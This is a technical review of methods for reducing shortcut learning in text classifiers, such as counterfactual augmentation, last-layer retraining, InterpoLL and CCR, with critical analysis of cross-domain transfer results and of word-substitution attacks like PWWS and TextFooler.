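Another way to balance the counts for "free" is to keep the 100 original reviews and count each of the 20 positive ones four times, so that both labels have a total weight of 80. This avoids bad edits because no text is edited, but it requires some positive reviews that contain "free". If all 100 reviews were negative, there would be no positive ones to reweight, whereas adding flipped copies would still balance the set. Reweighting also counts any labelling mistake among the 20 four times.

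To apply this idea, a developer has to find the exceptions. Ravuru and Srivastava find them with UNMASK's rules, after the verification stage has confirmed that the classifier uses those rules. Each rule, combined with the labels, sorts the training texts into groups. Ravuru and Srivastava sample equally from the groups and retrain only the classifier's last layer on the balanced sample, keeping the rest frozen. This works if the frozen part already represents the useful evidence and the problem is that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

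On CivilComments, the online comments that Ravuru and Srivastava used for toxicity detection, retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% but lowered its overall accuracy from 92.59% to 90.99%. An earlier experiment by other researchers, with hand-labelled groups, reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. Rules based on single words, which had passed the same statistical filter, gave 68.2%.

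On NLI, retraining the last layer did not help, and it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 3.4 points. Product of experts did better on NLI. It pairs the classifier with a weak model whose only input is whether each rule is true, and trains the two to predict the label together, so the classifier gains little from learning what the rules already predict. A reweighted version raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was only 64.7%. On IMDB, where UNMASK had found no shortcuts in use, retraining the last layer on the rejected opinion-word rules left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1%.

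Fixing one kind of error can also cause another. With product of experts, UNMASK's rules made BERT more accurate on harmless comments than single-word rules did, but less accurate on toxic ones, for each of the eight identities. A website using the classifier trained with UNMASK's rules would wrongly flag fewer harmless comments but miss more abuse.

A cheaper way to find exceptions is to train a weak classifier and note its mistakes. A weak model tends to learn the easiest patterns, so the texts it gets wrong are often those where a shortcut fails. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, do this with a small relative of BERT. Their method, InterpoLL, then trains the main classifier on mixtures of representations:

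z = (1 − λ) · f(x_typical) + λ · f(x_exception)

Here f gives a text's representation, both texts have the same label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. A favourable review that mentions Spielberg might be mixed with a favourable review that the weak model misjudged. The mixture is still favourable, but the name contributes less to it. The exceptions themselves are not mixed during training.

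InterpoLL raised accuracy on the minority groups of CivilComments from 63.5% to 73.9%, compared with 69.8% for last-layer retraining with known groups in the same experiments. Overall accuracy fell by only half a point. On NLI pairs outside MNLI, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 75.6%. Larger models also improved, including one with 3 billion parameters. One drawback is that InterpoLL treats every text its weak model misclassifies as an exception, including texts that are simply difficult or mislabelled.

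CCR, which Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, propose, makes its counterfactuals inside the model:

1. Fine-tune BERT with an added layer of 128 or 150 features, and penalise correlations between them, so that shortcuts and useful evidence end up in separate features.
2. Sort the training texts in each class by whether this model labels them correctly, and give more weight to the smaller group.
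3. Freeze everything except the last layer.
4. Set one feature at a time to zero, and retrain the last layer to rely on features that are both necessary and sufficient for the correct label.

The formula for the last step, Zhou and Zhu's lower bound on a feature's necessity and sufficiency, is printed with an error. It takes the probability of the correct label with the feature and subtracts the probability of a *wrong* label without it. If the correct label has a probability of 0.9 with or without the feature, this gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which would make a useless feature look important. The valid bound subtracts the probability of the *correct* label without the feature, which gives zero. Even the valid bound measures a feature's effect on the prediction, so it can favour a shortcut in any training text where the shortcut works. The extra weight on misjudged texts has to counteract that.

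On CivilComments, CCR raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 70.7% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.6% to 90.0%. Zhou and Zhu measured how much each part of CCR contributed, using restaurant and business reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Most reviews in Shakespeare's style had the higher rating. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with ordinary training, 85.8% with feature selection, 86.6% with feature separation, and 88.7% with all the parts together. These figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

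The gains on CivilComments don't rank the methods, because the ordinary classifiers they started from differ by up to six points. A more practical basis for choosing is what each method needs beyond labelled texts:

| Method | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| AGC and ACWG | A source of antonyms |
| C2L | A pretrained model that suggests substitute words |
| MASKER | Nothing further, since it finds keywords by attention |
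| Invariant risk minimisation | Two or more sources in which the shortcut's strength differs |
| Last-layer retraining with UNMASK | Large language models, and a shortcut that a line of code can detect |
| InterpoLL | A weaker model that fails on the exceptions |
| CCR | Mistakes by its own first-stage model that reveal the exceptions |

### When a word should keep some influence

Most of these methods try to make predictions independent of the suspicious feature. Bansal and Sharma (2023) argue in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* that this does harm when the feature has some real effect on the label. Their example is a rating inside a film review, such as "8/10". The rating shouldn't outweigh plainly hostile text, but it is useful evidence of the reviewer's opinion when the text is ambiguous.

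They propose to estimate the feature's effect on the label, τ, and train the classifier to show the same effect. In its simplest form, the method adds this penalty for each feature:

(f(text with the feature) − f(text without it) − τ)²

Setting τ to zero gives full invariance. In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma instead add copies of the training texts with the feature inserted or removed. A larger τ makes a copy more likely to get a different label.

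τ is hard to estimate because an ordinary classifier's response to the feature is too large if the classifier has learned a shortcut. Bansal and Sharma correct this estimate using the classifier's errors, and give most weight to texts where the feature is unexpected, such as a mild comment that contains "kill". In one test with a planted effect of 50 points, BERT's uncorrected estimate was off by 17.4 points and the corrected one by 1.5.

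The next table compares full invariance with matching the estimate. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of label and whether the feature is present.

| Feature | Ordinary training | Effect set to zero | Effect set to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted word in comments | 87.8% / 51.0% | 87.0% / 52.0% | 87.6% / 52.4% |
| "Kill" in comments | 79.4% / 65.2% | 78.9% / 65.9% | 79.7% / 66.3% |
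| High rating in film reviews | 89.0% / 56.3% | 89.3% / 68.0% | 89.4% / 63.4% |

On comments, matching the estimate scored higher on both measures, but by less than a point. On film reviews, which inspired the objection, setting the effect to zero gave almost the same overall accuracy and a group average 4.6 points higher. Both versions still relied heavily on the ratings. With the effect set to zero, the classifier was right on only 33% of negative reviews with a high rating. Deleting the ratings raised that to 79% but lowered overall accuracy to 78.7%. This is better evidence for the objection, since it shows how much accuracy a classifier can lose when a useful feature is removed completely.

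The accuracy of an estimated effect also depends on the labels. In a large set of online comments, Bansal and Sharma estimated that "gay" raised the probability of a toxic label by 22 percentage points and "black" by 13, and they suspect the raters were biased. The estimate for "guys" was close to zero, although 58% of the comments containing it were toxic. Training a classifier to match the estimate for "gay" would build the raters' bias into it, so Bansal and Sharma let the developer set the effect to zero for fairness.

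Their method gives each word one average effect, but "free" matters in some reviews and not in others. Careful counterfactuals can treat each review separately. Suppose that 10 of the 80 negative reviews are like "I'm just glad it was free", and an editor reverses these by replacing "free". The copies that still contain the word are then 70 positive and 20 negative, which makes the totals 90 positive and 100 negative. The word keeps a slight link to negative reviews, and the edited pairs give the classifier examples of where that link is real. AGC can't do this because it uses one word list for the whole dataset. ACWG could, since it selects words separately in each text, but only if its search picks "free" in those 10 reviews and not in the other 90.

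## Do the gains carry over to other domains?

Counterfactual training should help most where the coincidences in the training texts no longer hold, so researchers usually judge it by a classifier's accuracy in a new domain. Song and colleagues made this the main test of ACWG. They used twelve datasets in three sets of four:

- Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods.
- Reviews from more varied sources, namely food reviews, Kindle book reviews and two collections of sentences about films (MR and SST-2).
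- Toxic and harmless comments, mostly from Twitter, in collections called Davidson, OffEval, Abusive and ToxicTweets.

The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on all four datasets in the same set. This gave 36 tests on a new domain and 12 on the training domain.

### The reported gains

The table shows BERT's accuracy with each method, averaged over the four test sets.

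| Source domain | Training texts | Plain BERT | AGC | MASKER | C2L | ACWG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 2,000 | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| DVDs | 2,000 | 71.9% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| Electronics | 2,000 | 79.3% | 79.7% | 77.3% | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| Kitchen goods | 2,000 | 75.7% | 78.9% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| MR | 7,108 | 82.9% | 84.4% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
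| Food | 21,085 | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 86.4% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Kindle | 7,350 | 84.9% | 84.7% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Davidson | 17,346 | 81.9% | 83.7% | 83.8% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| OffEval | 13,240 | 82.4% | 84.6% | 82.8% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Abusive | 2,767 | 84.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| ToxicTweets | 21,410 | 84.6% | 85.6% | 83.3% | 85.6% | 86.2% |

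ACWG has the highest average for every source. It beats plain BERT by 3.3 points on average and C2L by 1.6, while AGC gains 1.3 points over BERT and MASKER only 0.3. ACWG's gain over BERT ranges from 8.95 points with DVD reviews as the source to 0.62 with Kindle reviews. On toxicity, its average lead over C2L is only 0.6 points.

Each average includes a test on the source's own domain, where there is less to gain. Without those tests, ACWG's average gain rises to 4.0 points over BERT and 1.9 over C2L. It beat BERT in 34 of the 36 transfers and C2L in 30. The median gain over BERT was smaller than the average, at 2.2 points. Three transfers (DVDs to electronics, DVDs to kitchen goods, and MR to food) gained 14 to 15 points each and account for 30% of the total gain over BERT.

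With RoBERTa, ACWG again has the highest average for every source. Its lead averages 4.4 points over plain RoBERTa and 1.4 over C2L. The gain over plain RoBERTa ranges from 1.4 points for Davidson to 8.6 for electronics.

### Problems with the comparison

Song and colleagues report a single accuracy for each test, without showing how much it varies across repeated runs, and some of the baselines look unstable. After training on electronics reviews, plain BERT scored 83.9% on book reviews but plain RoBERTa scored only 69.5%. RoBERTa is usually the better model, so the 14-point gap probably reflects an unlucky run or unsuitable settings. Any method that avoided this problem would seem to transfer well compared with the RoBERTa baseline.

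The plain models may also have had too little training. With 2,000 reviews, batches of 64 and five passes through the data, a model gets only about 160 updates. ACWG gets the same number, but it also learns from four altered copies of each review. Its average gain over BERT is 4.9 points for the four sources with 2,000 reviews and 2.5 for the other eight. For RoBERTa, the gains are 6.6 and 3.3. The Abusive dataset doesn't fit this explanation, since it is nearly as small and ACWG gained only 1.8 points there with BERT. Training the plain models for longer would have shown whether too little training was the cause.

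Some classifiers scored higher on a foreign domain than on their own. BERT trained on electronics scored 75.4% on electronics, 83.9% on books and 84.2% on kitchen goods. Some of the test sets must be harder than others, so the difference between a source score and a target score is a poor measure of reliance on shortcuts. BERT trained on MR scored 85.5% on MR and 92.0% on SST-2, for a different reason. SST-2's sentences come from the same collection of film reviews as MR's, so the two are hardly separate domains, and MR's training set probably contains some of SST-2's test sentences.

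When one label is much more common than the other, a method can also gain accuracy just by making the classifier predict that label more often. About 77% of the food reviews are positive, so a classifier that called every review positive would beat plain BERT trained on MR, which scored 70.0%. ACWG scored 84.0%. About 83% of the Davidson comments are toxic, so a classifier that called every comment toxic would score about the same as plain BERT trained on OffEval (82.2%) and ACWG (83.8%).

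For each method, Song and colleagues kept the model version that scored highest on the source domain's test set. This inflates all the scores on the source domain, but it is fair for the transfer scores because it uses no target data. As mentioned earlier, they also chose ACWG's settings by target accuracy, which is a bigger concern.

### A second set of transfers

Cheng and colleagues, whose method selects words by necessity and sufficiency, tested it with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) on six transfers between food reviews, IMDB and SST-2. They reported a spread of between 0.1 and 0.8 points for each score. Their method beat the plain model in all 18 tests, by an average of 2.0 points, and had the highest score of any method in 14. The smallest gain, 0.1 points for RoBERTa from SST-2 to IMDB, was well within the spread.

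Song and colleagues also tested two of the transfers. Each cell lists the plain model's accuracy, then the method's.

| Model and transfer | Song and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, food to SST-2 | 70.6% / 76.4% | 74.8% / 77.8% |
| BERT, SST-2 to food | 81.0% / 86.5% | 81.3% / 84.4% |
| RoBERTa, food to SST-2 | 75.0% / 84.5% | 80.9% / 81.7% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 to food | 79.7% / 90.2% | 85.0% / 89.9% |

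ACWG's final scores are higher than the rival's in three of the four rows, but plain RoBERTa starts five to six points lower in Song and colleagues' experiment than in Cheng and colleagues'. Measured against Cheng and colleagues' baselines, ACWG's average gain in these four rows would be 3.9 points instead of 7.8. This comparison is rough because the two teams prepared the food reviews differently.

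Across the six transfers, switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more on average than adding Cheng and colleagues' method to BERT. The method raised BERT's average from 80.7% to 83.1%, while RoBERTa scored 85.1% without it.

### What a transfer gain can mean

Vocabulary and style also change between domains, so accuracy on the target domain can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For example, BERT learns something in pretraining about words like "leaks", which hardly appear in DVD reviews. A training method that helps the classifier use that knowledge would raise its accuracy on kitchen reviews even if it removed no shortcuts.

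The own-domain tests suggest that some of the benefit is of this general kind. Shortcuts still work on text from the source domain, so a method that only removed them should lose a little accuracy there, as invariant risk minimisation did. ACWG instead raised BERT's own-domain accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, and Cheng and colleagues' method raised own-domain accuracy by 1.1 points across their three models. Both methods gained more on transfers (4.0 and 2.0 points). Reduced reliance on shortcuts could explain the difference, but so could other factors.

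High accuracy on a new dataset can also hide a shortcut. If the source and target datasets share a misleading correlation between a word and a label, using it raises accuracy on both. For example, a toxicity classifier that treats the names of identity groups as signs of abuse may transfer very well from one dataset to another, and a method that removed this shortcut could lower its score.

### Reversing a link on purpose

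*Bot Meets Shortcut*, by Zheng, Wan and colleagues, provides a cleaner test by controlling the link between cue and label. It studies programs that detect social bots, automated accounts that imitate people. The researchers used four cues that shouldn't identify a bot: the sentiment, emotion, topic and values expressed in an account's posts. For each cue, they chose training accounts so that the cue matched the label, for example cheerful bots and angry humans. They then tested the programs on the reverse pairing, here angry bots and cheerful humans, and separately on a balanced mixture.

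The accuracies below are for a detector that reads posts with RoBERTa, tested on accounts where the link is reversed. The last column gives the accuracy when the researchers also trained RoBERTa on rewritten posts.

| Cue and dataset | Trained without the link | Trained with the link | With the link, after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Cresci-2015 | 94.5% | 56.5% | 86.4% |
| Sentiment, Cresci-2017 | 88.4% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
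| Sentiment, Twibot-20 | 68.2% | 5.1% | 41.5% |
| Average of all four cues and three datasets | 84.8% | 45.5% | 68.1% |

An accuracy of 5.1% means the detector followed the cue almost every time. It can also do so with high confidence. In one experiment with a reversed link, 946 of 1,002 predictions had a confidence of at least 90%, although nearly all of them were wrong.

Zheng and colleagues report an average relative fall in accuracy of 32% across both kinds of test, for text-based detectors and ones that also use the network of accounts. Their remedies brought an average relative improvement of 56%. Relative figures exaggerate gains from a very low start. A rise from 5.1% to 41.5% is a 715% improvement, but the detector is still worse than a coin toss. In percentage points, the remedy in the table recovered slightly more than half of the accuracy the text-based detector had lost.

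This remedy makes the opposite kind of edit to ACWG. A language model rewrites an angry post to sound cheerful but keeps whatever marks the author as a bot, which changes the cue but not the label. The researchers also specified which cue the language model should change. A general debiasing method that doesn't target a particular cue averaged 43.4% on the reversed accounts, slightly worse than doing nothing. ACWG also has to work without the shortcut being identified in advance.

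The test isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers selected real accounts rather than editing them. Cheerful bots may differ from angry ones in other ways, such as who runs them. Still, a fall from 88.4% to 28.7% is much more direct evidence of a shortcut than a lower score on kitchen reviews.

### Edited pairs against ordinary pairs

The most discouraging results come from natural language inference, with counterfactuals that people wrote. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used the NLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had paid workers to edit. They trained RoBERTa on three kinds of data:

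- 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and their edited versions.
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs.
- The 1,700 originals alone.

They trained 20 models on each dataset, varying the settings, and drew five samples of ordinary pairs. They tested the models on MNLI, which covers many more kinds of writing than SNLI's photo captions. Adding the edited pairs to the originals raised accuracy, but median accuracy was no higher than with the same number of ordinary pairs. Other researchers had already found a similar result for reading comprehension.

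This is probably because edited pairs repeat most of their words. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals alone. A minimal edit isolates one difference but adds less new wording than a separate example would.

Huang and colleagues also used test sets for particular weaknesses, such as antonyms, numbers and spelling errors. Results were similar for most of them, but not for negation. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the correct label. Models trained with the edited pairs did worse on this test than models trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than models trained on the 1,700 originals, so the counterfactuals seem to have strengthened a shortcut in this case.

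Comparing equal numbers of examples is the right test when people write the edits, because a worker may need about as long to edit a pair as to write one. That comparison matters less for ACWG, whose edits take only computing time. For a company with 2,000 labelled reviews, automatic counterfactuals are worth having even if 2,000 more labelled reviews would be better. But Song and colleagues' comparison with plain BERT can't show that the extra copies helped because they were counterfactual.

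### Why edits can teach too little

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute such results to a problem described earlier, in which a classifier learns to rely less on label-deciding words that the edits leave in place. Suppose an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in "The two children near the lady are eating something", turning an entailment into a contradiction. A classifier trained on many such pairs learns to rely on the verb, and may then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something", where only the number differs from the original sentence.

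Their mathematical version gives each text a label y of +1 or −1 and three groups of numerical features. Groups 1 and 2 decide the label, and group s is a shortcut. Each group equals y times its mean (μ₁, μ₂ or μ_s) plus random noise of variance one. The means of groups 1 and 2 together have length one, and so does μ_s. The classifier is a weighted sum that minimises squared error. Let a = ‖μ₁‖², the share of the label-deciding evidence that lies in group 1. The best weights are then:

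| Training data | Group 1 | Group 2 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | μ₁/3 | μ₂/3 | μ_s/3 |
| Originals, and copies with groups 1 and 2 reversed | μ₁/2 | μ₂/2 | 0 |
| Originals, and copies with only group 1 reversed | μ₁/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the ideal result, since the shortcut loses its weight even though nobody identified it. In the third row, the shortcut still loses its weight, but so does group 2. Group 2's values stay the same while the label changes, so the classifier can't distinguish it from a shortcut.

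To compare the first and third rows, Joshi and He use test texts in which the shortcut features are pure noise, and they measure the average squared distance from the ideal classifier's output. For the originals alone this error is 1/6. With copies that reverse only group 1 it is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If the edits touch 80% of the evidence, the error falls to 1/18. If they touch 20%, it rises to 1/3, twice what it was without any counterfactuals. The two errors are equal at a = 1/2. (Joshi and He print a threshold of about 0.77, which doesn't follow from their definitions, but the argument holds with either number.)

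This argument fits AGC better than ACWG, because ACWG's altered texts have no label. In ACWG, an unedited word like "masterpiece" therefore keeps its usual link to positive reviews, and the contrastive part of the training only makes the word useless for telling the original text from its altered copy.

### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He then tested the idea on real text. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type or, for comparison, on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The columns show RoBERTa's accuracy on different types of edit, averaged over five runs.

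| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Number words changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

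Training on word replacements improved accuracy on word replacements but lowered it on all five other types by three to six points. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, did better and beat ordinary pairs on three types. Some results vary by up to five points between runs, so single comparisons are unreliable, but the overall pattern fits the theory. ACWG's antonyms and masks are most similar to the word replacements.

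The result was milder for yes-or-no questions about a passage. Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with examples built from one type of edit. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including from 65.8% to 77.4% on word replacements themselves and from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed number words. Training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases. So training on one type of edit can improve accuracy on others, at least when most of the training examples are ordinary.

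Several experiments with MNLI as the target explain why earlier studies had disagreed. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy rose as the researchers used more types of edit. With all types included, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. The effect also depended on the model, as edited data made no clear difference to BERT (60.2%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary data) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. A model with more pretraining can apparently learn more from varied ordinary text, so it loses more when edits replace that text.

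The workers' editing habits also strengthened two known shortcuts. Workers often created contradictions by adding "not", so hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often than before. On MNLI pairs where such a hypothesis isn't a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. High word overlap also became more closely tied to entailment.

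### Gains in English, losses elsewhere

Language models now write most counterfactuals, but NLI is still difficult. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models write counterfactuals in six languages, then added them to the training data of a multilingual BERT. In one experiment, they trained the classifier only on English text and tested it in all six languages. The second column of figures is the average for Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili.

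| Counterfactuals written by | NLI accuracy in English | NLI accuracy in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 71.7% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 70.9% | 55.7% |

If a change of language counts as a change of domain, the gains did not carry over. The counterfactuals helped when the training and test texts were similar but hurt when they differed.

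The researchers also tested the classifiers on English NLI pairs that people had edited. Accuracy fell from 38% to 26% with Qwen's counterfactuals and to 34% with those from each of the two larger models. The researchers conclude that the counterfactuals made the classifier less robust on this task, but the evidence is thin. All the scores are even whole numbers, which suggests a test set of about 50 pairs, so a four-point fall would be two pairs. Even without counterfactuals, the classifier was barely better than guessing among three labels. When the training data covered all six languages and included translations of the English counterfactuals into the other five, the English score rose by two points, which would be one pair.

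In topic classification, by contrast, training on English text raised accuracy on human-edited English texts from 68% to between 82% and 86%, while accuracy on ordinary English texts barely changed. Wang and colleagues blame the mixed results mainly on the quality of the rewrites, many of which changed a model's prediction without changing the correct label.

### Richer edits

If narrow edits are the problem, broader ones should help. Howard and colleagues' looser rewrites for sentiment are a test of this. Their language model had to keep the words for what a review is about, such as "movie" or "plot devices", but could change the rest. In one version, the model also kept the review's neutral opening. It rewrote a review whose writer "can't wait to buy" a game for the PS2 to say the writer "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". AGC's antonym swap for the same sentence only changed "unfortunately"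 to "fortunately", which left the sentence positive.

They also controlled for the amount of data. Every training set in the next table has 8,173 sentences from film reviews, and in all but the first row 2,203 of them are counterfactuals. The classifier is RoBERTa, and each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Counterfactuals included | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
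| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Antonym swaps (AGC) | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Looser rewrites that keep the opening | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Human edits | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

This partly answers Huang and colleagues. For sentiment, looser rewrites can help more than the same number of ordinary sentences, but the gain was only 1.5 points on Amazon reviews and 0.8 on Twitter posts, and there was none on Yelp. Human edits did better than the looser rewrites on Twitter. Sentiment may also be an easier case than NLI.

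Edits that change too much of a text can reduce accuracy. When Howard and colleagues dropped the requirement to keep the subject words, the rewrites became new reviews with little connection to the originals, and accuracy fell on every test set except ordinary IMDB reviews. Increasing the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 continued to improve accuracy on expert-edited film reviews, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off, which suggests that the classifier was adapting to films. In a sample of 50 rewrites that kept the opening, only about half changed the sentiment, although the antonym swaps did worse.

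With RoBERTa, AGC raised the source averages in Song and colleagues' experiment by 2.6 points. In Howard and colleagues' 30 runs, it had almost no effect on average across the three outside domains. Both results can be right, because the datasets differ. But if plain RoBERTa was unusually weak in Song and colleagues' experiment, the weak baseline explains part of the gains there for both AGC and ACWG.

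## Tests by word-substitution attack, edited text and swapped gender words

Accuracy in a new domain is indirect evidence about shortcuts, because much else changes too. A more direct test is to edit the texts and check whether the classifier responds as a careful reader would. Song and colleagues ran two such tests on ACWG. In one, attack programs replaced a few words in each text to mislead the classifier. In the other, the researchers swapped gender words such as "she" and "he".

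A word-substitution attack starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly. It estimates which words the prediction depends on most, then replaces them one at a time with words of similar meaning until the predicted label changes or there are no words left to try. These edits should not change the correct label, so any change of prediction counts as an error. The usual measure is after-attack accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier still labels correctly.

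### PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler

Song and colleagues used three attacks, which differ in how they choose words and what they replace them with.

| Attack | How it ranks words | Replacement | Limits on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | By the effect of hiding the word and the effect of its best substitute | A dictionary synonym, or another name of the same type | None beyond the choice of substitutes |
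| TextBugger | By sentence, then by the effect of deleting each word | A misspelling or a related word | The whole text must stay similar |
| TextFooler | By the effect of deleting each word | One of up to 50 closely related words | Same part of speech, and the text must stay similar |

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS. For each word, it looks up synonyms in WordNet, a large database of English words, and picks the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Call this fall ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency S, which is the fall when an unknown token takes the word's place. It then replaces words in order of

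score_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i

Saliency has only a mild influence on the order. A word with a saliency of 0.3 gets 1.35 times the weight of one with zero saliency, so a slightly better substitute can outweigh the difference.

PWWS handles names separately from other words. It replaces a name with the most common name of the same type that doesn't occur in texts with the correct label. In "This Spielberg film was wonderful", it might replace "Spielberg" with the name of a director whom only unfavourable reviews mention. This swap is a good test for shortcut words, since no careful reader would change the label in response.

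The TextBugger attack (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) first finds the sentences that most strongly support the predicted label. For each important word in them, it tries five changes and keeps the most damaging. Four of these alter characters, turning "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish", and the fifth substitutes a related word such as "silly". Misspellings often work because they aren't in the classifier's vocabulary, but people can still read them.

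*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which looks for substitutes in a set of word vectors built to place synonyms close together. Ordinary word vectors can also place words with opposite meanings close together, because such words occur in similar contexts. Li and colleagues give the example of "better" as the nearest neighbour of "worst". If several substitutes would change the prediction, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original.

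These attacks can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy when nothing limits the number of changes. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on the film-review sentences in MR and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. It changed about 17% of the words on MR and 14% on Yelp, or roughly three words in an MR sentence of average length and 21 in an average Yelp review.

### ACWG under attack

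Song and colleagues let each attack change one, two or three words, to limit changes in meaning. They tested BERT, C2L and ACWG on eight datasets: MR, SST-2, the food and Kindle reviews, and the four toxicity collections. They left out the four sets of Amazon product reviews because they estimated that the search would take more than 24 hours on four graphics processors.

The results appear only as curves, without numerical values. Accuracy fell for every model as more words were changed. Song and colleagues report that C2L and ACWG resisted the attacks better than BERT in most cases, and that ACWG did better than C2L. They also report that ACWG's advantage over BERT tended to grow with the number of changed words, and attribute this to training on word groups.

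A growing advantage can have another explanation. Suppose each further replacement reverses 10% of one classifier's remaining correct predictions and 7% of another's. The table shows the share of correct predictions that remain.

| Words changed | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 81.0% | 86.5% | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 72.9% | 80.4% | 7.5 points |

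The stronger classifier here handles each word slightly better, and the difference accumulates. It has no special ability to handle combinations. It would be more informative to know whether ACWG's lead also grows over C2L, which trains on single words, but Song and colleagues describe the trend only for BERT.

It is also unclear whether they attacked each model separately. They write that they attacked the test sets and then tested the different models on the result. If they made one set of altered texts by attacking BERT, the comparison would favour the other models, because the program would have chosen every word to mislead BERT. The other models' advantage could then grow with the number of words simply because the texts became more tailored to BERT's weaknesses.

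Leaving out the Amazon reviews matters because they are long and because ACWG's cross-domain gains with BERT were largest there on average. Attacking only a sample of them would have taken less computation. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which tests a newer defence with PWWS, TextFooler and other attacks, also samples 1,000 from each. However, an attack limited to three word changes would still have been weak on a long review.

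### Do the attacks keep the meaning?

A changed prediction is an error only if the correct label stays the same. One of Ren and colleagues' examples replaces "great" with "big" in "This is a great show". The words are synonyms in some contexts, but here the edit removes the praise. PWWS also treats numbers as names. In a hostile review that gave a film "1/10", it changed only the rating, to "7".

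*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds that four widely used substitution methods often produce replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One reason is that methods using WordNet ignore differences between a word's senses. The usual sentence-similarity filters miss many of these failures. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

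The attacks' designers reported more favourable results. Li and colleagues found that readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the texts TextBugger had altered. Ren and colleagues asked six workers to label film reviews before and after PWWS altered them to fool two classifiers. The workers' accuracy fell from 98% to 93% in the test with one classifier and from 93% to 88% in the test with the other.

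Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They showed 378 people short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks, which did not include TextBugger.

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer had altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Altered by PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
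| Altered by TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Altered by any of the nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

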